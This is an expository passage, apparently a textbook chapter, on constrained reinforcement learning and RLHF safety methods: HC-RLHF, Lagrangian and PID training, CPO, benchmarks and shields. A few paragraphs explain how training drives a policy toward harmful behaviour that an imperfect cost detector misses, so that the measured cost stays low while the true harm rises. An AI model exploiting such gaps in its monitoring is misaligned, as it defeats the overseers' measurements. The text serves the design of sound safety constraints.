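A model that meets the limit on training prompts may still break it on new ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a statistical test for this. Its method, HC-RLHF, trains the model under a stricter limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. It then computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost for prompts held back from training, and returns no model if the bound is above the limit. With the error rate set at 10%, at most one run in ten should return a model that breaks the limit.

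In 30 trials, HC-RLHF never returned such a model. This is consistent with the guarantee, but a method that failed 5% of the time would also have no failures in 30 trials about one time in five. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. It judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30.

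The guarantee covers only the cost model's score, not harm that the cost model misses. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues left out the terms that Dai and colleagues had used to fix the score's zero point. Comparisons alone do not determine where 0 lies, so it is unclear how much harm a limit of 0 permits.

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address the weakness of averages by comparing the new model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model, percentile by percentile. They require the total improvement to exceed a threshold. They report that their method produces less harmful responses than Safe RLHF, including on prompts unlike those in training, with competitive helpfulness. However, the measure counts only the percentiles that improve, so a model could pass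 by making mild responses milder while its worst responses got worse. The method can reduce this risk by giving more weight to the highest costs.

PbCRL, the method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, changes how the cost model learns. In a preliminary test on a billion-parameter model, an AI judge gave PbCRL win rates of 82.1% for harmlessness and 80.7% for helpfulness, compared with 76.5% and 79.4% for Safe RLHF.

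Other researchers have removed the cost model. SafeDPO (2026) trains the language model directly on pairs of responses. If annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, it swaps the two, so the model learns to prefer the safe one. *BSO* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) derives a family of such methods from a reward that subtracts a constant for every unsafe response, and SafeDPO is a special case. As the constant grows, the best policy approaches one that never gives an unsafe response.

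This simplifies training, but it brings back the fixed penalty and the need to search for its value. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight values from 5 to 50 on a small model. The best was 30, and results got worse from 40 upwards. They report a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than either Safe RLHF or SafeDPO on two small models, but their main measure of harmlessness was itself a learned cost model.

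*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates a response. Its results also depend on the learned scores.

### Written rules and learned classifiers

Most people find it easiest to give a rule in ordinary language, such as "keep off the ledge when it is icy". Wachi and colleagues cite work from 2021 that uses such sentences as constraints, and consider the approach promising now that language models are so capable. But something still has to decide whether a particular trip broke the rule. In Safe RLHF, annotators made this kind of decision using written descriptions of the 14 categories, and the cost model learned to imitate their decisions. A classifier could judge trips against the owner's sentence in the same way, but it could misinterpret the sentence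 or misjudge the trip.

In *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) put a learned safety classifier inside a probability constraint, such as a limit of 1% on the chance of a harmful response. They measure how often cases with a given verdict are actually unsafe on a separate set of labelled examples, and the constraint uses that frequency instead of the verdict itself. For example, if 12 of 1,000 labelled examples that the classifier judged safe are harmful, a verdict of "safe" carries a risk of about 1.2% and does not satisfy a 1% limit.

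These examples also influence training, so the system could fit them too closely. Kim and colleagues correct for this with a conservative version of the test. They report that, at the same level of performance, their results are up to 28 times safer than those of earlier methods in production planning, 140 times in reinforcement learning and 3 times in text generation. They prove that the probability limit holds under certain conditions, including that the labelled examples resemble the cases that arise in use.

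### What missed falls do to the limit

Suppose a learned detector decides whether each of the robot's trips included a fall. It misses a share m of the falls and raises a false alarm on a share f of the safe trips. If the true failure rate is q, then

measured failure rate = (1 − m)q + f(1 − q).

The table shows what happens when the owner holds the measured rate to 2% and the robot maximises its return.

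| Falls missed | False alarms | True failure rate | Share of trips by the ledge | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 25% | 8.3 |
| 30% | 0 | 2.86% | 46% | 8.7 |
| 30% | 1% | 1.45% | 11% | 8.1 |
| 30% | 2% | 0 | 0 (detour only) | 5 |

With 30% of falls missed and no false alarms, the true fall rate can reach 0.02/0.7 = 2.86%. The robot therefore takes the ledge on 46% of trips. The owner sees a failure rate of exactly 2% and a higher return than before, so the error looks like an improvement.

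False alarms make the constraint too strict, and even a low rate matters because safe trips are so common. A false-alarm rate of 2% uses up the entire limit and forces the robot onto the detour. A single accuracy figure does not separate false alarms from misses. The cost model in the second round of Safe RLHF classified 84.54% of responses correctly, but whether the other 15% made the constraint too loose or too strict depends on how many were errors of each kind.

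### Why training can make the misses more frequent

A miss rate measured before training may be too low for the trained policy. Suppose the owner tests the detector on equal numbers of falls on the ledge and in the corridor. It misses 50% of the ledge falls and 10% of the corridor falls, or 30% overall. During training, the measured failure rate is 2.5% on the ledge and 0.9% in the corridor. With a limit of 2% on the measured rate, the robot takes the ledge on 69% of trips and falls on 3.75% of all trips. The same detector now misses 47% of falls, because a larger share of them happen on the ledge than in the test.

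A detector that missed 60% of ledge falls would let the robot take the ledge on every trip, just as a sensor that missed all of them did. Training favours behaviour with a high reward and a low recorded cost, and harmful behaviour that the detector misses often has both. A policy can also reach situations that were absent from the detector's training data. Safe RLHF gives some indirect evidence that unfamiliar cases are harder to classify. Its cost model's accuracy on safety labels fell from 95.62% in the first round to 84.54% in the second, which introduced red-team prompts. Dai and colleagues retrained the cost model for each round, so the drop shows that the new data were harder to classify, not that the language model had learned to exploit the cost model's errors.

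*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* argues that learning costs from comparisons can also produce another error, because comparisons teach a model to rank episodes correctly but not how bad the worst ones are. One collision often leads to several more, so a few episodes have very high costs, which a standard cost model tends to underestimate. Training with a standard cost model produced a true average cost of 26.97 in a simulated navigation task with a limit of 20, and 50.78 in a harder task with a limit of 40.

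### Margins and fresh labels

The simplest correction is to tighten the limit. If the detector misses 30% of falls wherever they happen, a measured limit of 1.4% keeps the true rate at 2%. If the misses are concentrated on the ledge, as in the example above, the true rate can reach 2.25% under the same limit. The owner would then need a limit of 1.3%, but could only work that out by knowing the miss rate on each route.

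PbCRL puts the margin in the cost model. A standard model learns to give unsafe episodes a cost above 0, but PbCRL uses a higher threshold, which raises its estimate of the average cost. In the navigation task, which had a cost limit of 20, this lowered the true cost to 18.50 and reduced the return from the standard model's 24.26 to 23.41. Doubling the threshold made the policy too cautious. Tightening the limit on the standard model also lowered the true cost, but gave a worse balance between reward and safety.

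Because the policy's behaviour changes during training, PbCRL regularly collects human labels for a small batch of episodes from the current policy, retrains the cost model on them, and adjusts the threshold until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share. Without this step, the true cost in the same task was 22.70, above the limit, so the margin chosen before training was not enough by itself.

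For the robot, labellers would have to check trips that the detector had passed as safe, since the missed falls are among them. With a true failure rate of 3.75% and 47% of falls missed, 200 such trips would contain only three or four falls. The owner would need many labels to measure the miss rate well, and more as the policy changed. The experiments with PbCRL also assumed that human labels contain no errors, whereas the annotators for Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two-thirds of the time. If people miss the same falls as the detector, relabelling will not find those falls.

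## Training for the highest reward within the constraint

Once the owner has chosen a cost and a limit, the task is to find the policy with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, a linear programme finds this policy exactly. Larger problems need trial and error, and most training methods adjust a penalty per unit of cost until the policy's cost settles at the limit.

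### Solving small problems exactly

Expected return is a complicated function of a policy's action probabilities, because early choices affect which states the agent reaches later. It becomes a simple weighted sum if we describe the policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The discounted visit frequency is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γP(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ²P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + …]

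These frequencies add up to 1, and both totals are linear in them:

R(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ) and Cᵢ(π) = Σ ρ(s, a) cᵢ(s, a) / (1 − γ).

Not every set of numbers is a possible set of visit frequencies. The agent can be in a state only if it started there or moved there, so every state s′ has a balance equation:

Σ ρ(s′, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ ρ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

The sum on the left is over actions, the one on the right is over states and actions, and μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The balance equations, the cost limits and the rule that no frequency is negative are all linear, so standard software can find the frequencies with the highest return. Dividing ρ(s, a) by the sum of the frequencies for all actions in state s gives the probability of choosing action a in that state.

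The programme needs one variable for each state-action pair. A robot arm with ten joints and ten positions per joint has ten billion states, so this approach is impractical for most robots.

It works well for the three routes. Each trip involves a single choice, so the visit frequencies are just the shares of trips by ledge, corridor and detour. Calling these x, y and z, the problem with a 2% limit on falls is to

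maximise 9.5x + 7.92y + 5z subject to 0.05x + 0.01y ≤ 0.02 and x + y + z = 1.

The solution is the mixture already given for this limit, x = 0.25 and y = 0.75, with an average return of 8.315.

### Why the best policy is random

If the robot always takes the corridor, it earns 7.92 and falls half as often as the limit allows. It earns more by taking the ledge on some trips, and it reaches the limit when it does so on 25% of them. If it instead took the ledge on 40% of trips and the detour on the rest, it would also fall on exactly 2% of trips, but it would earn only 6.8.

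Even a large problem has an optimal policy with little randomness. A linear programme that has an optimal solution has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints. Here there is one balance equation per state and one limit per cost, and each state the agent visits needs at least one non-zero variable, for the action taken there. So with a single cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state, and only between two actions.

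The owner could avoid random numbers by sending the robot along the ledge on every fourth trip. This gives the same averages, but the policy then needs a trip counter, which makes it depend on history.

### How a price on cost finds the optimum

Instead of solving the constrained problem directly, we can charge the agent a price λ for each unit of cost above the limit and credit it for each unit below. This gives the Lagrangian:

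L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves. For a feasible policy, the penalty term never reduces L below the policy's reward, so D(λ) is at least as high as the constrained optimum for every λ ≥ 0. The lowest value of D(λ) is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the constrained optimum.

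| Price λ | Ledge | Corridor | Detour | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 | 7.92 | 5 | 9.5 |
| 20 | 8.9 | 8.12 | 5.4 | 8.9 |
| 39.5 | 8.315 | 8.315 | 5.79 | 8.315 |
| 60 | 7.7 | 8.52 | 6.2 | 8.52 |

The lowest value, 8.315 at λ = 39.5, matches the result of the linear programme, so the gap is zero. The multiplier is also the rate at which the average return rises as the owner loosens the limit. Raising the limit from 2% to 3% would add 39.5 × 0.01 = 0.395 to the average return.

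The gap is zero only because the robot may randomise. If it had to use the same route on every trip, the best feasible choice would be the corridor at 7.92. The lowest D(λ) would still be 8.315, leaving a gap of 0.395.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero in every ordinary CMDP with bounded rewards and costs and a strictly feasible policy, meaning one whose costs are strictly below their limits. Averaging the action probabilities of two policies does not in general average their returns, so the proof averages their visit frequencies instead. If two policies are the best for two different limits, the average of their visit frequencies satisfies the balance equations, so some policy produces it. That policy's return and cost are the averages of the original two, so the best return at the average limit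 is at least the average of the two best returns. The best return is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard theorem then gives a gap of zero.

Strict feasibility is sufficient for a zero duality gap but not always necessary. With a limit of zero falls, no route can stay strictly below the limit, yet any penalty of 292 or more per fall still gives the correct value of 5. The theorem depends on a single known model. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the gap is above zero when a transition probability is uncertain.

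Paternain and colleagues extend the result to neural networks, which can only approximate the best policy. If a network's action probabilities are within ε of the target in every state, its visit frequencies differ from the target's by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. The loss goes to zero as ε does, but the approximation has to be very good when the agent plans far ahead. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 allows a total difference of 1, which is half the largest possible difference.

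### The Lagrangian training loop

In practice nobody knows the right price in advance, so training searches for the price and the policy together. The Lagrangian method starts with a price, often zero, and repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes, recording rewards and costs separately.
2. Estimate the average cost per episode, Ĉ.
3. Update the multiplier to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where η is a step size.
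4. Update two networks, called critics, that predict future reward and future cost.
5. Adjust the policy to increase R − λC.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost because the multiplier λ can change quickly, which would make a single prediction of reward minus λ times cost out of date. It also divides the policy's objective by 1 + λ, since a large λ would otherwise cause very large changes to the policy.

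Suppose the robot learns its route this way, with η = 100 and a starting penalty of zero. For simplicity, assume that each batch measures the failure rate exactly and that the robot always takes the best route at the current penalty. It begins on the ledge, where the failure rate is 3 percentage points over the limit, so the penalty rises by 3 after each batch and first exceeds 39.5 after 14 batches. With 100 trips per batch, the robot has fallen about 70 times by then, while a 2% limit would allow 28 falls.

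The penalty for a fall is now 42, and the robot switches to the corridor. Its failure rate there is 1 percentage point under the limit, so the penalty drops to 41, 40 and then 39. The robot then goes back to the ledge for one batch, and the penalty returns to 42. This cycle repeats forever. Over each cycle the robot takes the ledge a quarter of the time, falls on 2% of trips and earns an average reward of 8.315, as in the linear programme. But each policy in the cycle always takes one route, so none of them is the optimal mixture. If the owner stops training while the robot is using the ledge, it will take the ledge on every trip and fall on 5% of them.

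Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that this problem is general. When the duality gap is zero, the search finds the right value but may never settle on a policy that achieves it. Their solution is to keep updating the Lagrange multiplier, which sets the weight on the cost, after training. During training, the agent practises with many different multipliers and learns a policy that takes the current multiplier as an input. In use, the multiplier rises and falls with the measured cost, and the agent switches behaviour accordingly.

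The long-run average cost then provably meets the limit with probability one. The average reward per step is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B bounds how far the cost at any step can be from the limit. A smaller step size therefore guarantees a reward closer to the optimum, but the penalty weight takes longer to adjust. The guarantee covers only the long run, so the cost can exceed the limit during the first month. It also requires the owner to keep detecting falls after deployment, since an undetected fall does not raise the penalty weight.

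### Damping the oscillations

Neural network policies change gradually instead of jumping between routes, which is another source of oscillation. The penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) rises while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes back down to the limit. By then the weight is too high, and the cost keeps falling well below the limit. The weight starts to drop, but it stays too high for some time and then becomes too low, and the cost rises above the limit again.

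Engineers know this behaviour from control systems such as thermostats and cruise control. Stooke and colleagues point out that the standard multiplier update is integral control, which responds to the running sum of past errors. In continuous time, with x for the policy's parameters, g for the violation and α for the multiplier's step size, training follows the equation of a damped oscillator:

ẍ + Aẋ + αg∇g = 0

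The matrix A, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost, provides the damping. With too little damping, the cost oscillates around the limit. Convergence proofs usually assume that the Lagrange multiplier changes much more slowly than the policy, but Stooke and colleagues note that this allows many unsafe policies before the multiplier takes full effect.

Their remedy is the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, one of the most common tools in engineering. It sets the price to

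λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × running sum + K_D × increase),

where the violation is Ĉ − d, the running sum adds up past violations without going below zero, and the increase is the rise in cost since the last batch, or zero if cost fell. The three gains K_P, K_I and K_D are settings that the designer chooses. Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

Suppose the limit is 25, the running sum is 200 and the average cost has just dropped from 26 to 22. With only the integral term, at K_I = 0.01, the Lagrange multiplier falls from 2 to 1.97. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 0.25 makes it fall from 2.25 to 1.22, so training can favor reward again before the cost drops much further. In the oscillator equation, the proportional term adds to the damping. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. The integral term is still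 necessary because without it the multiplier would fall to zero whenever the cost was exactly at the limit.

Stooke and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gym with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small. With integral control alone, they saw oscillation or overshoot in most environments. Raising the integral gain K_I reduced this, but made the Lagrange multiplier swing between extremes and lowered the return. Adding the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping returns high. It also reduced violations over a wide range of K_I in all four environments where they varied the gains. In a task where a four-legged robot presses buttons, adding the derivative term also removed the overshoot.

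The right controller gains depend on the scale of the reward. If every reward is ten times larger, the right Lagrange multiplier on the cost is also ten times larger, and a controller with the old gains takes much longer to reach it. Stooke and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient at each update. Learning then progressed almost identically when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1 or by 10.

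### Constrained Policy Optimization

The Lagrangian method reacts to violations after they happen. *Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced CPO, which is designed to make every policy during training satisfy the constraint. Before each update, CPO predicts whether the new policy will do so.

The prediction uses the cost advantage A_C(s, a), which is how much more the agent can expect to incur by taking action a in state s than by following its current policy π. For any new policy π′,

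C(π′) = C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the average is over the states and actions that π′ would produce. The difficulty is that the agent has only collected data with π, so it doesn't know which states π′ would visit. CPO uses the states from π instead, which is accurate if the two policies are similar. It chooses the new policy to

maximise E[A(s, a)] subject to C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π′, π) ≤ δ.

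Here A is the corresponding advantage for reward, and KL is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities change. The limit δ on this change defines a "trust region" in which the prediction should be reliable.

The worst-case error follows in two steps. Using states from the wrong policy changes the predicted cost by at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities, where ε is the size of the largest average cost advantage of π′ in any state. Pinsker's inequality says that this distance is at most √(KL/2), and therefore at most √(δ/2). Combining them gives

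C(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

This bound is often too loose to be useful. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the permitted excess is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, no policy can have a discounted cost above 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any policy. Reducing the excess to 1 would require a δ about 20,000 times smaller, and training would make very little progress. *Constrained Policy Optimization* also derives an update that would satisfy the constraint every time, but does not use it in practice because its steps would be too small.

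A further approximation makes the update fast enough for neural networks. Let g be the gradient of the reward objective, b the gradient of the cost, and H the matrix that describes how the divergence grows as the parameters θ change. CPO treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy, which gives the update

θ′ = θ + H⁻¹(g − λb) / κ,

where κ is the multiplier for the trust region. The price λ is still there, but CPO calculates a new one for every update instead of adjusting the old one. It then shortens the step if the predicted cost is too high. If no policy within the trust region appears feasible, it ignores reward and takes a step that only reduces cost.

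In the original experiments, CPO did better than a Lagrangian baseline. Simulated robots had to run in a circle without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples without touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and almost exactly at it in the simplest tasks. The baseline usually met the limit by the end but often broke it along the way. When the baseline trained the four-legged robot on the circle task, the cost, averaged over ten runs, stayed roughly within the limit until the robot learned to run, around the 350th update. The cost then rose faster than the baseline could raise its penalty weight. Starting with a penalty weight of 1,000 kept the simplest robot safe but could greatly reduce its return.

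### The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

Two years later, Ray and colleagues obtained the opposite result. They compared the methods in 18 Safety Gym environments, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode and three random seeds per environment. The table gives return and excess cost at the end of training as fractions of those for unconstrained PPO. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add an adjustable penalty for unsafe steps to PPO and to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm on which CPO is based.

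| Method | Return, all 18 | Excess cost, all 18 | Return, four-legged robot | Excess cost, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.0 | 0.021 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.054 | 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.552 | 1.065 |

CPO earned the highest return, but largely by breaking the limit. With the four-legged robot, it exceeded the limit by more than unconstrained PPO did. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting the limit but lost most of the return, and with the four-legged robot they learned almost nothing useful.

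Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that their environments were harder than the earlier ones. A difference in the cost may also have contributed, since the 2017 experiments mostly used a stricter cost that included a learned prediction of entering an unsafe state soon, and Ray and colleagues left out this prediction. They tuned all the methods by hand and warn that the results may not show any method at its best.

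Joshua Achiam worked on CPO, Safety Gym and the PID method. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) presents them as a sequence in which Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted the return to Lagrangian methods. Achiam also cautions that Safety Gym tests whether a learning procedure is well designed, not whether a system is safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards are only crude versions of real ones.

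### Later results on similar tasks

*On-Policy Algorithms*, an undated results page from the OmniSafe software library, compares methods published up to 2022 on a successor to Safety Gym. The cost limit is again 25. Six tasks reward a simulated robot for moving but limit its speed, and eight involve navigating around hazards. The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost was within the limit.

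| Method | Speed tasks within limit (of 6) | Navigation tasks within limit (of 8) | Highest average cost in navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6 | 0 | 48.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 3 | 55.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 | 2 | 40.0 |
| TRPO with PID | 6 | 4 | 30.0 |
| TRPO with early termination | 6 | 8 | 25.0 |

The methods differ little on the speed tasks. In navigation, CPO exceeded the cost limit every time, while PID control kept the cost closest to the limit among the methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier. Some methods exceeded the limit only slightly, such as TRPO-Lagrangian with a cost of 25.1 on one task, and costs varied a lot between runs. The low returns are a bigger concern. In the two tasks where a car-like robot presses buttons, unconstrained methods earned about 20, but the first four methods in the table each earned less than 1.

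Early termination caps the cost by ending an episode once it has used up its cost budget. It earned more reward than TRPO-Lagrangian on six of the eight navigation tasks. It suits a robot that can stop safely, but would be a poor choice for a car on a motorway, where stopping may be the most dangerous thing to do.

More recent work constrains the probability of a bad episode instead of the average cost. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) introduces Canary, which extends CPO to constraints such as "at most 2% of episodes may cost more than d". Simply giving CPO a cost of 1 for each episode over the limit would provide too little information to update the policy reliably, because a batch of 100 episodes would contain only about two of them.

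Canary instead estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the cost from all the episodes and applies Cantelli's inequality:

P(cost > d) ≤ σ² / (σ² + (d − μ)²), when μ is below d.

For the right-hand side to be at most 2%, the mean must be at least 7 standard deviations below the limit. The bound is very conservative because it holds for any distribution. If costs followed a normal distribution, about 2 standard deviations would be enough.

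Tangri and Calliess tested Canary on a walking robot with a limited battery (EcoAnt), navigation around hazards (PointGoal) and a small grid with icy tiles (IcyLake). They ran each method with 30 seeds, and the table shows averages over the second half of training. CVaR-CPO limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

| Method | EcoAnt: over limit | Return | PointGoal: over limit | Return | IcyLake: over limit | Return |
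|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 69.4% | 1,321 | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.0 |
| CPO | 3.0% | 203 | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 3.8% | 123 | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Canary | 0.2% | 81 | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

Of these four methods, Canary had the fewest episodes over the limit in every task and the lowest return. About four of its 30 runs exceeded 2% in each of two tasks, PointGoal and IcyLake, which the averages don't show. In PointGoal, CVaR-CPO stayed within 2% in as many runs as Canary and had a higher return.

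The caution did guard against a real danger, however. In EcoAnt, the mean ended about 6 standard deviations below the limit. Under a normal distribution, the chance of a violation would be one in a billion, but the actual rate was about two million times higher. Assuming a normal distribution to recover some of the lost return would therefore have been a serious mistake.

Canary inherits CPO's worst-case bound, which also loosens as the discount factor approaches 1. The experiments did not discount costs, so the bound provides no guarantee for them, and the evidence for Canary is the measured results. Canary's estimates are stable only if the share of episodes with some cost is larger than the share allowed to exceed the limit. A robot that falls on at most 2% of trips would not meet this condition if falls were the only cost, so the owner would have to record a more common cost, such as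 time spent near the edge.

### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes the agent cannot collect new episodes, as when it must learn a treatment policy from old hospital records. The Lagrangian loop then fails at its first step, because nobody can run the current policy to measure its cost. The designer has to estimate the cost from decisions that other people made, which is called off-policy evaluation. *Constrained Policy Optimization* describes this as challenging and avoids it by keeping each new policy close to the one that collected the data.

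Training from a fixed log also leaves errors uncorrected, because no new data is added. Suppose the owner has a log of 60 ledge trips and many corridor trips. If the true failure rate on the ledge is 5%, there is a 19% chance that the log contains no more than one fall. The estimated rate is then 1.7% or less, so the ledge appears to satisfy the 2% limit. The linear programme therefore sends the robot there on every trip, and it falls on 5% of them. In live training, those falls would raise the penalty for falling and drive the robot back to the corridor.

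The optimiser makes this worse in larger problems, because a few of the hundreds of possible policies will look safe by luck, and it picks those with high returns. The owner can reduce the risk by testing the chosen policy on trips held back from training, as HC-RLHF does with prompts, or by using a cautious estimate of each failure rate. If the log contains no ledge trips, neither remedy helps, and it is safest to forbid the ledge.

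### Choosing a method and reading the curves

When a problem is small enough to list every state and the model is trustworthy, the linear programme is the best choice. It gives the exact optimum, the mixture that achieves it, and how much reward would be gained by loosening each limit.

For a neural network policy with a limit on average cost, a Lagrangian method with PID control is a sensible default. It is almost as simple as the basic version, and the benchmarks give little reason to prefer CPO. A designer who needs a limit on the probability of a bad episode could try Canary if costs are frequent and a large loss of return is acceptable. None of these methods makes training itself safe. If even one fall during training is unacceptable, the robot should train in a simulator or with something that blocks dangerous actions.

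Whatever the method, the designer should plot the return, the cost and the multiplier together, because the same cost curve can have different causes.

| What the curves show | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier both swing, and the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle later | Integral control with too little damping | Add a proportional term |
| The multiplier jumps between extremes and the return is low | K_I is too high | Lower K_I and add a proportional term |
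| Cost jumps when the agent learns a new skill | The price is rising too slowly | Add a derivative term |
| The multiplier keeps rising but cost stays above the limit | No feasible policy exists, or training cannot find one | Train on cost alone to see how low it can go |
| Cost is far below the limit and the return is close to zero | The price started too high or overshot | Start lower, or wait to see whether it recovers |
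| The multiplier stays at zero | The limit is too loose to matter, or the sensor is missing events | Check some episodes by hand |

Curves averaged over several runs can hide most of these signs. Two runs that swing in opposite directions average out to a flat line, and one unsafe run is hard to see when averaged with nine cautious ones. The designer should look at each run separately and then test the policy the robot will use, since the last policy in a run may come from the wrong part of a cycle.

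## Blocking unsafe actions as the agent acts

Under the Lagrangian method, the robot fell about 70 times before the penalty made it take the corridor, because nothing checked its actions before it carried them out. Even after training, a policy that exactly meets a 2% limit occasionally drives the robot off the ledge, and the limit doesn't help identify when the robot is about to fall. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) consider expected-cost limits unacceptable where a single failure would be catastrophic, and in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* they instead require a failure probability of zero.

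Blocking an action in advance requires knowing that it is dangerous. An agent that can learn this only from its own experience has to encounter the danger first. If the robot has a 5% chance of falling from the ledge on each trip, it will take 20 trips on average to fall for the first time. If that fall would destroy the robot, the information has to come from a source other than the robot's own experience.

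### Starting from good behaviour and asking a teacher

The older methods use outside knowledge to steer exploration. One uses recordings of a teacher doing the task to set the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. García and Fernández report that sensible initial estimates greatly reduced collisions with obstacles in simple grid worlds. But the agent keeps exploring and eventually reaches a state that the recordings do not cover.

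Another approach uses the demonstrations to learn a model of how the system moves. The agent works out a policy inside the model, where crashes do no damage, and only then tries it on the real machine. Learners trained this way have flown helicopters better than their teachers. The approach has the same weakness, though, because the model is only as good as the demonstrations, and exploring beyond them is risky.

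A teacher who stays available during learning can cover some of these gaps. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller, and need not be an expert. The hard part is deciding when the teacher should take over. In a 1997 method that García and Fernández describe, the agent asks for help when its best and worst actions have similar estimated values. This works badly in a maze, where nearly all actions have similar values because the agent can easily undo a wrong turn. Their own method hands control to the teacher when the current state is too far from any state the agent has visited safely. They found that a fixed distance could trigger the handover too late, and in later work made the teacher's intervention gradually more likely as the distance grew. The teacher can also watch constantly and step in at any time, but this takes a lot of someone's time, and there is no rule for when to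 intervene.

Unfamiliarity is also an imperfect sign of danger. A robot has a 46% chance of making its first 15 trips on the ledge without falling, and the ledge would then count as familiar. A shield avoids this mistake by calculating what each action can lead to.

### Building a shield

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes the usual way to build and use a shield. The designer writes a safety specification, often as a temporal-logic formula, and builds a model containing only the features that matter for safety. Software then computes the risk of every action in every state, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield allows the actions whose risk is below a chosen threshold.

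Suppose the robot is driving straight towards a drop at the end of the ledge. The model can include only the robot's speed, from 0 to 3 cells per step, and the number of free cells ahead, and leave out its battery, cargo and destination. At each step the robot brakes, holds its speed or accelerates, changing its speed by at most 1, and then moves forward at the new speed. It falls if it moves more cells than are free ahead of it.

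The calculation works backwards from the fall. At speed 2 with no free cells, even braking moves the robot one cell, so a fall is certain and the state is lost. Speed 3 with zero or one free cell is lost for the same reason. A state is also lost if every action leads to a fall or to a lost state. The next round therefore adds speed 3 with two free cells, where braking takes the robot to the last cell at speed 2. Another round adds no states, so the calculation stops. The table shows the actions that avoid both falls and lost states.

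| Speed | 0 free cells | 1 free cell | 2 free cells | 3 free cells | 4 free cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hold | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate | hold, accelerate |
| 1 | brake | brake, hold | brake, hold | any | any |
| 2 | lost | brake | brake | brake, hold | brake, hold |
| 3 | lost | lost | lost | brake | brake |

This table is the shield. If the robot starts outside the lost states and the model is correct, it cannot fall, whatever the agent proposes. Checking only the next move would not guarantee this. At speed 2 with four free cells, such a check would allow the robot to accelerate, because it would move three cells and still be on the ledge. But it would then be at speed 3 with one free cell, and no later action could prevent a fall.

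A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions, so the learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe, for example with braking or with the safe action that has the highest estimated return. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, although Pranger and Könighofer warn that the replacements can bias what the agent learns.

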